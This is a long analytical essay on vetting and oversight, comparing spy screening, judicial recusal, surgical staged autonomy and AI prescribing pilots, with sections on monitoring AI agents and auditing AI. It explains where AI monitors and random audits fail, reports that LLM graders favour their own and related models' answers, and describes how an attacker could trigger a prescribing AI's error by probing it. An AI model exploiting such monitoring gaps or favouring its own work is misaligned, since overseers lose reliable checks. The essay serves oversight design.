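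Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. The bureau never gave him a polygraph test. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, raised suspicions about him in 1990, but nobody followed up. The FBI spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley, who had passed a polygraph. It identified Hanssen only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for a file that included a recording of Hanssen's voice.

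Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed a polygraph test in 1994. She spied out of conviction and took almost no money, so a check of her finances could reveal little. A colleague reported a suspicion about her in 1996, but an investigator interviewed her and dropped the matter. Intelligence about an unidentified Cuban agent later led investigators back to her, and the FBI arrested her in September 2001.

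In all three cases, someone close to the spy had noticed something, and the decisive evidence came from a counterintelligence investigation. Today's continuous vetting might have flagged Ames's deposits, though he had an explanation ready. It would probably have found nothing on Montes. We can't estimate how often screening fails from three famous failures, because candidates whom the agencies rejected and employees who decided against spying get little publicity.

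### Warning signs in hindsight

The warnings about these spies fit the pattern in a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, in which colleagues or supervisors had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand in 97 per cent of cases. The researchers started with known saboteurs and looked back, so the figure does not show that managers could catch nearly every saboteur by acting on such behaviour. A manager who receives a worried report has to predict whether the employee will commit sabotage.

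Suppose 10 of 100,000 workers will commit sabotage, and that 97 per cent of saboteurs and 10 per cent of everyone else behave in a worrying way at some point. Colleagues will notice about 10 saboteurs and 9,999 harmless people who are angry about a missed promotion, drinking too much or going through a divorce. About 1 in 1,000 of the people who cause concern is a saboteur.

The 10 per cent in this example is invented. To estimate the real figure, researchers would have to ask the same questions about workers who never did anything wrong as well as saboteurs, but few investigators interview the colleagues of a harmless employee. Hindsight also inflates the 97 per cent, since people who learn that a colleague was a saboteur will search their memories for signs and reinterpret what they remember, as Sharif Mobley's colleagues may have done.

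Under these assumptions, worrying behaviour raises the chance that someone is a saboteur about tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. That is still far too low to justify dismissal, but it is high enough to justify a conversation or an offer of help, which would also benefit many of the harmless people.

### An AI monitor

A company that gives AI agents access to its systems might use an automated monitor to flag harmful actions. Suppose the agents take a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor detects 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. This monitor is far more accurate than the polygraph in the table. On most days it flags all 10 harmful actions, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 1,000 is correct. That proportion is lower than the sensitive polygraph's because harmful actions are a hundred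 times rarer in this example than spies were in the polygraph example.

If a person needed five minutes to check each flag, the company would need about 104 people working eight-hour days. If it first sent the flags through a second monitor with the same error rates, about 110 a day would remain, roughly 10 of them true, and two people could check them all. This works only if the two monitors make independent mistakes, which two copies of one model would not.

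AI monitoring has one clear advantage over the polygraph because a more accurate test can follow a flagged action. Doctors can use an imperfect screening test because a more accurate one often follows it, but the National Research Council noted that the polygraph has no such follow-up. If the company keeps full records, a reviewer can see exactly what the AI agent read and did, restore the same conditions in a sandbox, and run the agent again a hundred times. The reviewer can also change one detail, such as an instruction or a password left in view, to find out what prompted the action. Investigators could not replay Ames's first meeting with the Soviets in this way. A replay will still be inconclusive if the records are incomplete or the reviewer does not understand the action well enough to judge it.

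The company also does not know the base rate of harmful actions. The figure of 10 a day was an assumption, and the table shows how much the results depend on it.

| Harmful actions per day | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,100 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 1 in 11 |

The number of flags is almost the same in the first two rows, so the company could not tell from the count which situation it was in. Checking every flag would help, but only with harmful actions that the monitor can detect, and it may detect fewer in use than in trials. A random audit would also find few of the harmful actions that the monitor missed. If 10 actions in a million are harmful, a reviewer who examines 1,000 at random has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one.

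## Judges and recusal

An automated monitor can check every action an AI agent takes, but nobody watches a US federal judge that way. The government vets judges thoroughly once and then appoints them for life. After that, the legal system relies mainly on judges' published reasons, on higher courts that can overturn their decisions, and on recusal, which keeps judges out of cases in which they have a stake.

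### One screening, then life tenure

The president nominates federal judges. The FBI investigates each candidate's background, and the Senate Judiciary Committee sends a long questionnaire about the candidate's career, writings, finances and possible conflicts of interest. The committee usually questions the candidate in public before the full Senate votes, and a simple majority is enough to confirm.

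After confirmation, most judges stay until they retire or die. Congress cannot cut their pay, and between 1789 and 2024 the Senate removed only eight of them. Judges do not need a security clearance, even to read classified evidence. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a lower-court judge. A council of other judges can reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases, but it cannot remove them.

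This protection is deliberate. If officials could retest judges regularly, as nuclear plants retest reactor operators, they could fail a judge whose rulings they disliked. The protection also means that a judge who becomes biased or ill after confirmation may stay on the bench for decades.

Requiring judges to give public reasons and allowing appeals make up for some of the missing supervision. A losing party can show an appeal court where the judge's reasoning went wrong, and the court can reverse the decision without deciding whether the judge was corrupt or mistaken. However, a biased judge may still write a convincing opinion, and appeal courts usually defer to trial judges on which witnesses to believe. Recusal removes the judge before any bias can affect the case.

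### When a judge must step aside

The main federal rule is section 455 of the US Code's Title 28, which appears in govinfo's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*. It has a general test and a list. Under the general test, judges must step aside from any case in which their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". They must also step aside if any of the listed conflicts applies:

- They are personally biased about a party, or personally know disputed facts.
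- They worked on the matter as a lawyer, or a colleague did while they practised together.
- They advised on the case in a government job, or gave an opinion on its merits there.
- They, their spouse or a minor child at home have a financial interest in a party or in the subject of the case.
- A close relative, such as a sibling or nephew, is a party, a lawyer in the case or a likely witness.

Personal bias is the only item on the list that concerns a state of mind, and an outsider could check all the others. The financial rule covers any ownership interest, "however small", so a judge who owns a single share in a company cannot hear a case against it. The rule usually does not cover shares held through a mutual fund, even if the judge has half a million dollars in the fund. It is a crude measure of temptation, but it is easy to apply.

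The parties cannot waive a listed conflict, but they can waive one that arises only under the general test if the judge first discloses it fully on the record. A judge who discovers that they own shares in a party after spending substantial time on a case may sometimes sell the shares and continue.

Judges normally decide for themselves whether to step aside. In the lower courts, a party who disagrees can ask a higher court to review the decision. Supreme Court justices also decide individually, but no court can review their decisions.

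### Caperton v. Massey

In 2002 a West Virginia jury ordered the A. T. Massey Coal Company to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton, a rival mine owner, and his companies. Massey planned to appeal to the state's highest court, where voters elect the judges. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin defeat a sitting member of that court. According to the opinion in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), published by Justia, Blankenship gave the legal maximum of $1,000 to Benjamin's campaign, gave almost $2.5 million to a political group that opposed the incumbent, and spent just over $500,000 on his own advertising and mailings. The total was three times what Benjamin's campaign committee spent. Benjamin won with 53.3 per cent of the vote.

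Caperton asked Benjamin three times to step aside, and Benjamin refused each time, saying there was no objective evidence of bias. The court twice overturned the $50 million verdict by three votes to two, with Benjamin in the majority.

The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009, by five votes to four, that Benjamin's participation had violated Caperton's constitutional right to due process. It did not find that he was biased or question his account of his own motives. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that courts can't easily review a judge's private search of their own motives, and that a judge may sincerely misread what is driving a decision. The Court therefore asked whether an average judge in Benjamin's position would face a serious risk of bias. It considered the size of Blankenship's spending relative to the rest of the campaign, its apparent effect on the election, and its timing,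 since it was foreseeable that the winner would hear Massey's appeal.

The Court had used similar reasoning in 1927, in a case about a village mayor who tried people for possessing alcohol and received extra pay only when he convicted them. It accepted that many mayors would not let $12 affect their judgment, but it still disqualified him because the arrangement would tempt an average person.

After the ruling, the West Virginia court heard the Massey appeal again without Benjamin and overturned the verdict for a third time. Benjamin may therefore have voted as an unbiased judge would have. A recusal test based on the probability of bias will remove some judges who would have decided fairly. These false positives do less harm than most in vetting, because the judge is removed from one case but keeps the job.

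### The Pinochet ruling

Britain's highest court applied an even simpler test to one of its own members. In November 1998, five of its judges ruled three to two that Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, had no immunity from arrest and extradition. The human rights group Amnesty International had joined the case to argue against immunity. Lord Hoffmann, who voted with the majority, had not told the parties that he was an unpaid director and the chair of a charity Amnesty controlled.

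A second panel of Law Lords set the ruling aside that December and published its reasons in January 1999. Pinochet's lawyers did not allege that Hoffmann was actually biased. English law already disqualified judges automatically if they had a financial stake in a case, and the panel extended this rule to judges who help run an organisation promoting a cause in the case alongside a party. Hoffmann's link to Amnesty was therefore enough to disqualify him, and the panel did not need to estimate the likelihood of bias, which the American court would later do in *Caperton*.

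A third panel, of seven judges, reheard the case. In March 1999 it ruled that the extradition could proceed, but on far fewer charges. Hoffmann could have spared the parties this second full hearing by disclosing his directorship at the start.

### Missed conflicts

Recusal depends on someone noticing the conflict. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* compared judges' financial disclosures with court records and found that 131 federal judges had heard 685 cases involving companies in which they or their families owned shares. The cases dated from 2010 to 2018, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judges Failed to Recuse in Hundreds of Cases*. The Daily Beast's *131 Judges Broke Law by Overseeing Cases With Conflict of Interest* reported that many of the judges said they had not known of the conflict, and that 56 notified the parties after the *Journal* contacted them. But 61 judges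 had traded shares in a party while its case was in progress, according to *Justice Roberts gets it wrong*, an article by the campaign group CREW.

The Hill's *131 federal judges failed to recuse themselves from cases* reported that about two-thirds of the rulings favoured the judge's financial interest. However, large companies may win about two-thirds of such rulings anyway. To tell whether owning shares affected the rulings, researchers would need to compare these cases with similar ones heard by judges who owned no shares in the companies.

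Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged a "serious problem of inadequate ethics training", according to Northeastern University's *Federal judges’ financial conflicts add to mistrust of the judicial system*. Roberts also pointed out that the 685 cases were less than 0.03 per cent of the 2.5 million civil cases filed in those years. This percentage makes the system look better than it was, because most cases present no conflict to miss. The share of conflicts that judges miss is a more useful measure of whether recusal works. If judges had owned shares in a party in 10,000 of those cases, an invented figure, they would have missed about 7 per cent of the conflicts.

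Congress responded in 2022 with a law that requires the judiciary to post judges' financial disclosures online. The next year the Supreme Court adopted its first written code of conduct, the *Code of Conduct for Justices* (2023), which describes itself as largely a codification of principles the justices already followed. The code created no way to enforce those principles, and Brookings' *The Supreme Court’s Code of Conduct* (2023) noted that there was no procedure for complaining about a justice other than impeachment.

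In February 2026 the Supreme Court announced software that compares the parties and lawyers in each case with lists of conflicts from the justices' offices. Parties must now include their stock ticker symbols in their filings, according to Howe's *Supreme Court updates recusals process*. A month earlier, Justice Samuel Alito withdrew from an oil case less than a week before the hearing because he owned shares in a company that was still involved in the lower court.

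Software can find a judge's shares in a named party, but it is less useful for finding indirect interests. In September Alito withdrew from a climate case against Suncor Energy and ExxonMobil. He owned no shares in either company, but he owned shares in other oil companies that might benefit from a ruling for the industry, as ABC News' *Alito steps aside in a major climate case* (2026) reported. He gave no reason for withdrawing, and had resisted calls to do so since the Court took the case in February.

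### The case against broad recusal

Unlike lower courts, the Supreme Court cannot replace a judge who withdraws from a case. Its members therefore speak of a duty to sit, meaning they should not withdraw merely for convenience or to avoid controversy. If one justice withdraws, the other eight may split evenly, which leaves the lower court's decision in place without settling the question for the country. A contributor to SCOTUSblog replied that because the Court has procedures for ties, there is no "necessity" for all nine justices to take part.

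That reply is convincing for one recusal but not for several. On 19 October 2026 the Court could not consider a copyright dispute, *BMG Rights Management v. Vetter*, because four justices had recused themselves and it needs six to act. The lower court's ruling stood by default. The four gave no reason, but all have book deals with publishers owned by Bertelsmann, which also owns BMG. The same four and one other justice had recused themselves from a case against Bertelsmann in 2025, with the same result (Hicks 2026, *Supreme Court Can't Take up Copyright Case*). The law professor Steve Vladeck concluded that one company was now effectively exempt from Supreme Court review in many of its cases. His *Bonus 258* (2026) discusses possible reforms. Nine judges offer less protection than they seem to if several share a publisher, much as a second launch officer adds little protection if the same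 threat would sway both officers.

Another objection is that parties will use recusal as a tactic. A company that fears a particular judge could hire the judge's nephew as a lawyer to force the judge out. In *Caperton*, Justice Antonin Scalia warned in dissent that the ruling would give lawyers another way to manipulate litigation, and Roberts complained that the "probability of bias" standard was too vague to guide judges. Kennedy answered that the facts were extreme and that similar rulings had not led to a flood of recusal requests.

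Clear rules leave less room for tactics, but the best remedy is to prevent conflicts. In 2021 the Free Law Project, which publishes judges' disclosures, recommended that Congress bar federal judges from owning shares in individual companies. The ban would be a small burden, since judges could still invest through funds, and it would remove a common reason for recusal. Shares accounted for 27 of the justices' 82 recusals in the Supreme Court's last term, according to a count by the watchdog group Fix the Court that Hicks cites.

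### Language models as graders

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers because people are slower and cost more. A model that grades its own answers, or those of a related model, is like a judge hearing their own case. In 2025, Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared scores from several AI graders with human ratings, to account for real differences in quality. They found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the quality justified and also favoured answers from other models by the same developer.

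A preference for one's own work is harmless if the work is better. To separate legitimate from harmful self-preference, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used questions with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. They counted a grader's preference for its own answer as legitimate when that answer was correct and the other model's was wrong, and as harmful when the reverse was true. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. Stronger models answered wrongly less often, but when they did, they were more biased towards their own wrong answers. Having the grader reason at length before judging reduced harmful self-preference. These results are from 2025 and may not hold for the newest models.

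Recusal suits this problem because it doesn't require anyone to explain why a grader prefers its own work. An evaluator could bar a model from grading itself or any model from the same developer. The rule would also need to cover models trained on the grader's output, because Dawei Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that graders favour those models. A developer's public statements may not reveal whose output a model was trained on, so an evaluator would need access to training records, just as a court needs judges' financial disclosures.

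Using a rival company's model creates a different conflict, because the rival could gain from a low score. In a similar case in 1973, the Supreme Court ruled that a board of optometrists could not judge a case against competing optometrists. An evaluator could use graders from several companies and have people check the answers on which the graders disagree. Even then, recusal would remove only favouritism, not the mistakes that unrelated models often share.

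### Independent auditors

The larger conflict of interest involves people and companies. A developer that tests its own model has a financial interest in the result, and an outside auditor may have one too if the developer hires and pays it. In *Caperton*, Kennedy likened Blankenship to a man who "chooses the judge in his own cause". Unless a law or contract provides otherwise, an AI company selects its own auditor, which is much the same even if both act honestly.

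Brundage and colleagues propose independence rules for AI auditors, many of them borrowed from financial auditing. Several of these rules resemble those for judges.

| Possible conflict | Federal judges | Proposal for AI auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Owning shares | None allowed in a party | None for lead auditors in the company they audit; others disclose theirs |
| Owning shares through a fund | Usually allowed | Needs more detailed standards |
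| Past work | No cases they worked on as a lawyer | A waiting period when staff move between auditor and company |
| Pay | A fixed public salary | A fee that does not depend on the findings, and no heavy reliance on one client |
| Selection | Usually random assignment by the court | Standard contracts, to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor |

The proposals on pay and selection are much weaker than the judicial rules. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed fee is not enough, because an auditor may still fear losing the next contract if its report is critical. They call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026. The closest equivalent to a court would be a public body that collects a fee from every developer and assigns the auditors itself. An auditor's future work would then no longer depend on favourable reports, but the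 body would need enough expertise to match auditors to companies and enough independence to resist lobbying from both.

Even ordinary safeguards for auditors' independence are difficult to apply to AI because there are so few leading developers. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least ten to stay within the 10 per cent limit, and there may not be ten frontier developers to audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

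Many of the people best able to examine a frontier model have worked for its developer or own shares in it, and shares in a private company are hard to sell at short notice. Excluding all of these people could leave too few qualified auditors, just as recusals can leave the Supreme Court without a quorum. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work on narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor, with their interests listed on a public register. They also want an oversight body that can inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

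The organisation behind these proposals, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), itself has ties to the industry. According to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, its funders include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have offered it free use of their models. No single donor provides most of its money. These ties matter less than they would for a commercial auditor, because AVERI mainly does research and runs pilot projects. It has also disclosed them, so readers can judge their importance.

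## Surgeons and supervised practice

A hospital usually knows within weeks whether a surgeon's patient died, bled or needed a second operation, whereas lawyers can argue for years about whether a judge decided a case correctly. Hospitals can therefore compare each surgeon's results with those of others and loosen supervision in steps as evidence of good performance builds up, an arrangement known as staged autonomy. Utah is now trying a version of it with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments.

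### The route to independent surgery

In the United States, a medical graduate who wants to be a general surgeon spends at least five years as a resident, a trainee who operates under qualified surgeons. Residents start by assisting, then perform parts of an operation, and later perform whole operations while a supervisor watches and can take over. The American Board of Surgery requires at least 850 operations. Residency tests how someone performs on real patients over a long period, although supervisors who have worked beside a resident for years may hesitate to fail them.

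The board then tests the candidate's knowledge in a written examination and their judgement in an oral one, in which surgeons describe cases and ask what the candidate would do and why. The candidate doesn't operate on anyone in either examination. The law requires a state medical licence but not board certification, though many hospitals require both.

A licence covers medicine in general, so each hospital also decides which operations a surgeon may perform there. It grants these permissions, called privileges, for single procedures or groups of related ones. A surgeon with privileges to repair hernias would need separate privileges to remove a pancreas. A committee reviews the surgeon's training, recent caseload and references, and searches the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary action.

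New privileges usually come with a period of closer review. An experienced surgeon, called a proctor, may watch the first few operations to see whether the newcomer can do the work in this hospital with this team. A handful of cases can reveal gross incompetence but is too few to distinguish a complication rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent. The hospital relies on its continuing review of the surgeon's record of patient deaths, complications and complaints to detect such differences.

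### Skill on video

The best-known evidence that watching surgeons operate can predict harm to their patients is a Michigan study, *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013). Twenty surgeons each submitted one video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know who was operating, rated each video from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers compared these ratings with the outcomes of 10,343 patients, adjusted for how ill they had been.

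| | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Second operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

Each quarter contained only five surgeons, so one unusual surgeon could shift these figures. The result is still striking because the surgeons chose their own videos and knew that colleagues would judge them. But a video, like a reactor operator's simulator test, is better evidence of skill than of everyday care.

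Later studies narrowed the finding. Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016), in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, found that patients of the highest- and lowest-rated surgeons had lost about the same amount of weight a year after surgery. Diabetes resolved more often among patients of the lowest-rated surgeons. Surgical skill seems to have affected the risk of complications more than the benefits of the operation.

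The ratings also did not predict complications in a related operation. In Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, the surgeons with the best and worst ratings for gastric bypass had nearly the same complication rates, 5.7 and 5.5 per cent, when they performed a sleeve gastrectomy, which removes part of the stomach. Skill may be specific to a procedure, or the sleeve operation may be easier, so that skill matters less. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, found evidence for the second explanation when they had surgeons rate videos of the sleeve operation itself. Those ratings did not track overall complications either, though surgeons with higher ratings had less bleeding and fewer second operations.

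The link also appears in bowel surgery. The review *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* lists a study of 171 patients in which 8.7 per cent of those whose surgeons passed a video assessment had complications, compared with 25 per cent of those whose surgeons failed it.

### Certification and experience

The evidence for formal assessments is weaker. US training programmes regularly rate residents on a national scale called the Milestones. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* (Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2024) found that ratings near the end of surgical training were associated with complication rates in early practice. But Kendrick and colleagues found no such association in general surgery, in a study cited in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys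 in Early Unsupervised Practice*.

In Japan, 1.7 per cent of patients died after oesophageal surgery by board-certified specialists, compared with 2.2 per cent after surgery by other surgeons, according to *Outcome research on esophagectomy analyzed using nationwide databases in Japan*. That is one fewer death per 200 patients, though some of the difference may come from the hospitals where certified surgeons work. Certification in Japan can be hard to get. *Trends in the Outcomes of Advanced Hepatobiliary‐Pancreatic Surgery* reports that only 37 to 53 per cent of candidates passed the examination for liver and pancreas surgery in 2021 to 2023.

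Surgeons who operate more often tend to have better results. A pooled analysis in *Hospital and surgeon volume versus outcomes after colorectal cancer surgery* found that the odds of death were about a third lower with high-volume surgeons. For hip replacement, *The effect of surgeon volume on outcomes after total hip arthroplasty* reports that the odds of death within three months were 1.8 times as high with low-volume surgeons. This may be because practice improves surgeons or because better surgeons attract more patients. A hospital can use the association to choose a surgeon in either case, but it should not assume that more operations will make a poor surgeon good.

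### Bristol

Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, began raising concerns about the death rate in children's heart surgery in 1990 and collected figures to support them. Senior doctors and managers did not act on his warnings. The surgeons believed they had unusually sick patients and that results would improve with practice. In January 1995 they operated on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday despite objections from colleagues, and he died.

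A public inquiry chaired by Ian Kennedy reported in 2001 that 30 to 35 more children under one had died after open-heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1991 and 1995 than would be expected at a typical unit. The inquiry found that the hospital had plenty of data on its results, but nobody was clearly responsible for examining the data and stopping the operations.

### Charts that raise an alarm

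The surgeons' explanation about sicker patients was plausible, and it could be refuted with a risk-adjusted chart but not with a raw count of deaths. Before each operation, a statistical model predicts the patient's risk of death from facts such as age and diagnosis. If the predicted risk is 5 per cent and the patient dies, the surgeon's running total rises by 0.95. If the patient survives, it falls by 0.05. The death of a patient with a predicted risk of 30 per cent adds only 0.70, so the chart penalises surgeons less for losing higher-risk patients. The total shows how many more patients have died than the model predicted, and an alarm sounds when it passes a limit.

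Suppose the limit is four extra deaths. If a surgeon's patients have a predicted risk of death of 5 per cent but 10 per cent of them die, there is one extra death every 20 operations on average, so the alarm will sound after about 80 operations. That takes about five months at 200 operations a year, but four years at 20 a year.

The hospital could set a lower limit, but then it would often investigate surgeons who had just been unlucky. In a year with 20 operations, a surgeon whose true death rate is 5 per cent has a 26 per cent chance of losing two or more patients. A surgeon whose true rate is 10 per cent has a 12 per cent chance of losing none, so a single year's results can make the worse surgeon look better.

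Surgical results are hard to judge when a hospital performs few operations. *Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery* estimates that a hospital would need to perform 25 to 29 liver or pancreas operations of a given type each year, for three years, to reliably detect a 15-point drop in the share of patients with a good overall result. Japan's society for this kind of surgery requires a detailed report from any hospital where at least 5 per cent of patients die within 90 days, measured over three years. A hospital with 20 operations in that time would reach the threshold with one death.

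### Christopher Duntsch

A chart is useful only if its findings follow the surgeon from one hospital to the next. Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon, began operating at a hospital in Plano, Texas, in 2011. In early 2012 he performed an operation that left a friend paralysed, and in March another of his patients bled to death after back surgery. The hospital let him resign in April with a letter stating that it had never restricted or suspended his privileges. Federal rules require hospitals to report restrictions that last more than 30 days, and resignations during an investigation, to the National Practitioner Data Bank, but the hospital filed no report.

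Dallas Medical Center gave Duntsch temporary privileges that July. Within days, one patient had died and another, Mary Efurd, had permanent injuries. Other surgeons complained to the Texas Medical Board, which suspended his licence in June 2013, almost a year later. A jury convicted him in 2017 of injuring Efurd, and he received a life sentence.

Duntsch had completed residency and held a licence. His first hospital had seen the harm he caused, so the later injuries could happen without anyone failing to detect the danger. A hospital that openly forces a surgeon out risks a lawsuit, whereas letting him resign quietly moves the danger to another hospital's patients. The Army officers who waited for Nidal Hasan to transfer had a similar incentive.

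### What a clean record proves

Suppose instead that a surgeon has performed 100 operations without a death. The true death rate could still be well above zero. If each operation carries a risk *p*, the chance of *n* operations in a row without a death is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate reasonably compatible with the record is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

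(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from new keyhole operations. The rule works when there are more than about 30 cases.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time at 200 operations a year |
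|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6 months |
| 500 | 0.6% | 2.5 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 years |

A single failure loosens the limit considerably. One failure in 500 cases is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.9 per cent.

The rule ignores everything known before the first case, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that this can lead to bad decisions. For a surgeon with 50 operations and no deaths, the rule gives an upper limit of 6 per cent on the death rate. But if similar surgeons lose 1 patient in 100, a hospital would be foolish to plan for 6 deaths in the next 100 operations. The hospital could instead count the earlier experience as, say, 100 operations with one death. Adding the surgeon's 50 operations then gives an estimated death rate of 1 in 150. This is sensible when there are many comparable surgeons. For a new kind of AI system, people may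 disagree about what counts as comparable, and the estimate then depends heavily on whose assumptions are used.

### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah of an AI system that issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. The system can choose only from approved skin treatments, and must refer severe cases, pregnant patients and some others to a human. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describe three stages.

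| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | Physicians review at least 10 per cent each month, and every case with a side effect or referral |

Accounts of the pilot's details vary. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage with one physician and a last stage with weekly samples. The system advances only if it agrees with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing.

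If none of the first 100 patients were seriously harmed, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm would be 3 per cent. But that limit applies to the AI and two physicians working together, because the physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before it reaches a patient. The rate at which they have to step in is better evidence about the AI alone. The 95 per cent agreement target allows five disagreements in 100 cases, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10 per cent.

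If the record is still clean at the 500th patient, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent. To reach 0.1 per cent from reviewed cases alone, physicians would need to examine 3,000 cases. In the third stage, when they review only 10 per cent of prescriptions, this would take 30,000 prescriptions. Reports from patients will add some evidence, but patients may never report a wrong treatment that simply fails to work.

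These limits may be adequate for acne creams, since most mistakes would be mild and reversible. The Utah Office of AI Policy says it requires more evidence as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo, and it has kept controlled drugs and emergency care out of its pilots. Five hundred cases without an error would be very weak evidence for an AI that could cause a death with one mistake.

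Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of correctness. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic recommends prescription renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that reviewers agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information in the rest. That rate would miss the acne pilot's target, but State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials showed the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two competent physicians differ on a tenth of cases, an AI cannot agree with both of them 95 per cent of the time. An AI could also score well by repeating a mistake that most physicians make.

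Utah's rules address some of what went wrong in Texas. A company must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to approving every prescription. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The reporting rule still relies on the company to recognise the event and report it, although independent auditors also examine the AI's decisions.

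The medical board was less satisfied with the Doctronic pilot. It learned of the agreement only after the pilot had begun, and in April it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state kept it running, with physicians reviewing every case. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises unanswered federal questions, including whether the system is a medical device that needs Food and Drug Administration approval.

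### How quickly AI can build a record

A surgeon who performs 200 operations a year takes 15 years to complete 3,000. An AI system can work through 3,000 stored cases in a day, and results from every copy of the same version add to one record. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, as saying that the company tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. If none of those cases had contained a dangerous error, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the rate of such errors at 0.03 per cent, far lower than the first 500 live patients could establish.

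O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, part of a statistics textbook, explains that the rule holds only if the cases are independent and the probability of failure stays constant. Stored cases, however, may all resemble each other. If only 50 of 3,000 test patients had dark skin, a record with no failures would put the upper limit on that group's failure rate at 6 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. Stored cases also cannot show whether a patient would develop a rash if the AI chose the wrong cream.

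### When the record stops applying

The probability of failure may change whenever a developer updates the model, so updates call for retesting. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned in a commentary on the Doctronic pilot that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption without the same scrutiny, according to TechTarget. Before counting cases the old version handled as evidence about the new one, a reviewer has to judge how similar the two versions are.

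A new task creates the same difficulty even if the model stays the same. Hospitals grant privileges by procedure for this reason, and Utah has moved in that direction. Under the original Doctronic agreement, the AI became eligible for approval to renew prescriptions without prior review after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one for each of the 200 drugs on its list. The state now requires 250 for each group of medications before that group can advance. With no failures in those 250, the upper bound on the group's failure rate would be 1.2 per cent, although a rarely used drug in the group could still have almost no record of its own.

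The assumption of a constant failure rate fails most completely when someone is trying to cause the failure. Suppose a prescribing AI makes a dangerous error only when a patient describes their history in a particular odd way, and 1 ordinary patient in 10,000 happens to do so. It would be unsurprising to see 3,000 cases in a row without the error. But someone who wanted the drug and discovered the wording could produce the error every time. Surgeons rarely meet patients who are trying to make them fail, whereas anyone can probe an AI system repeatedly and share what works. An update on the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, but outside testers who tried to attack the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged harm to typical users unlikely because of the pilot's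 safeguards, which include a block on controlled drugs.

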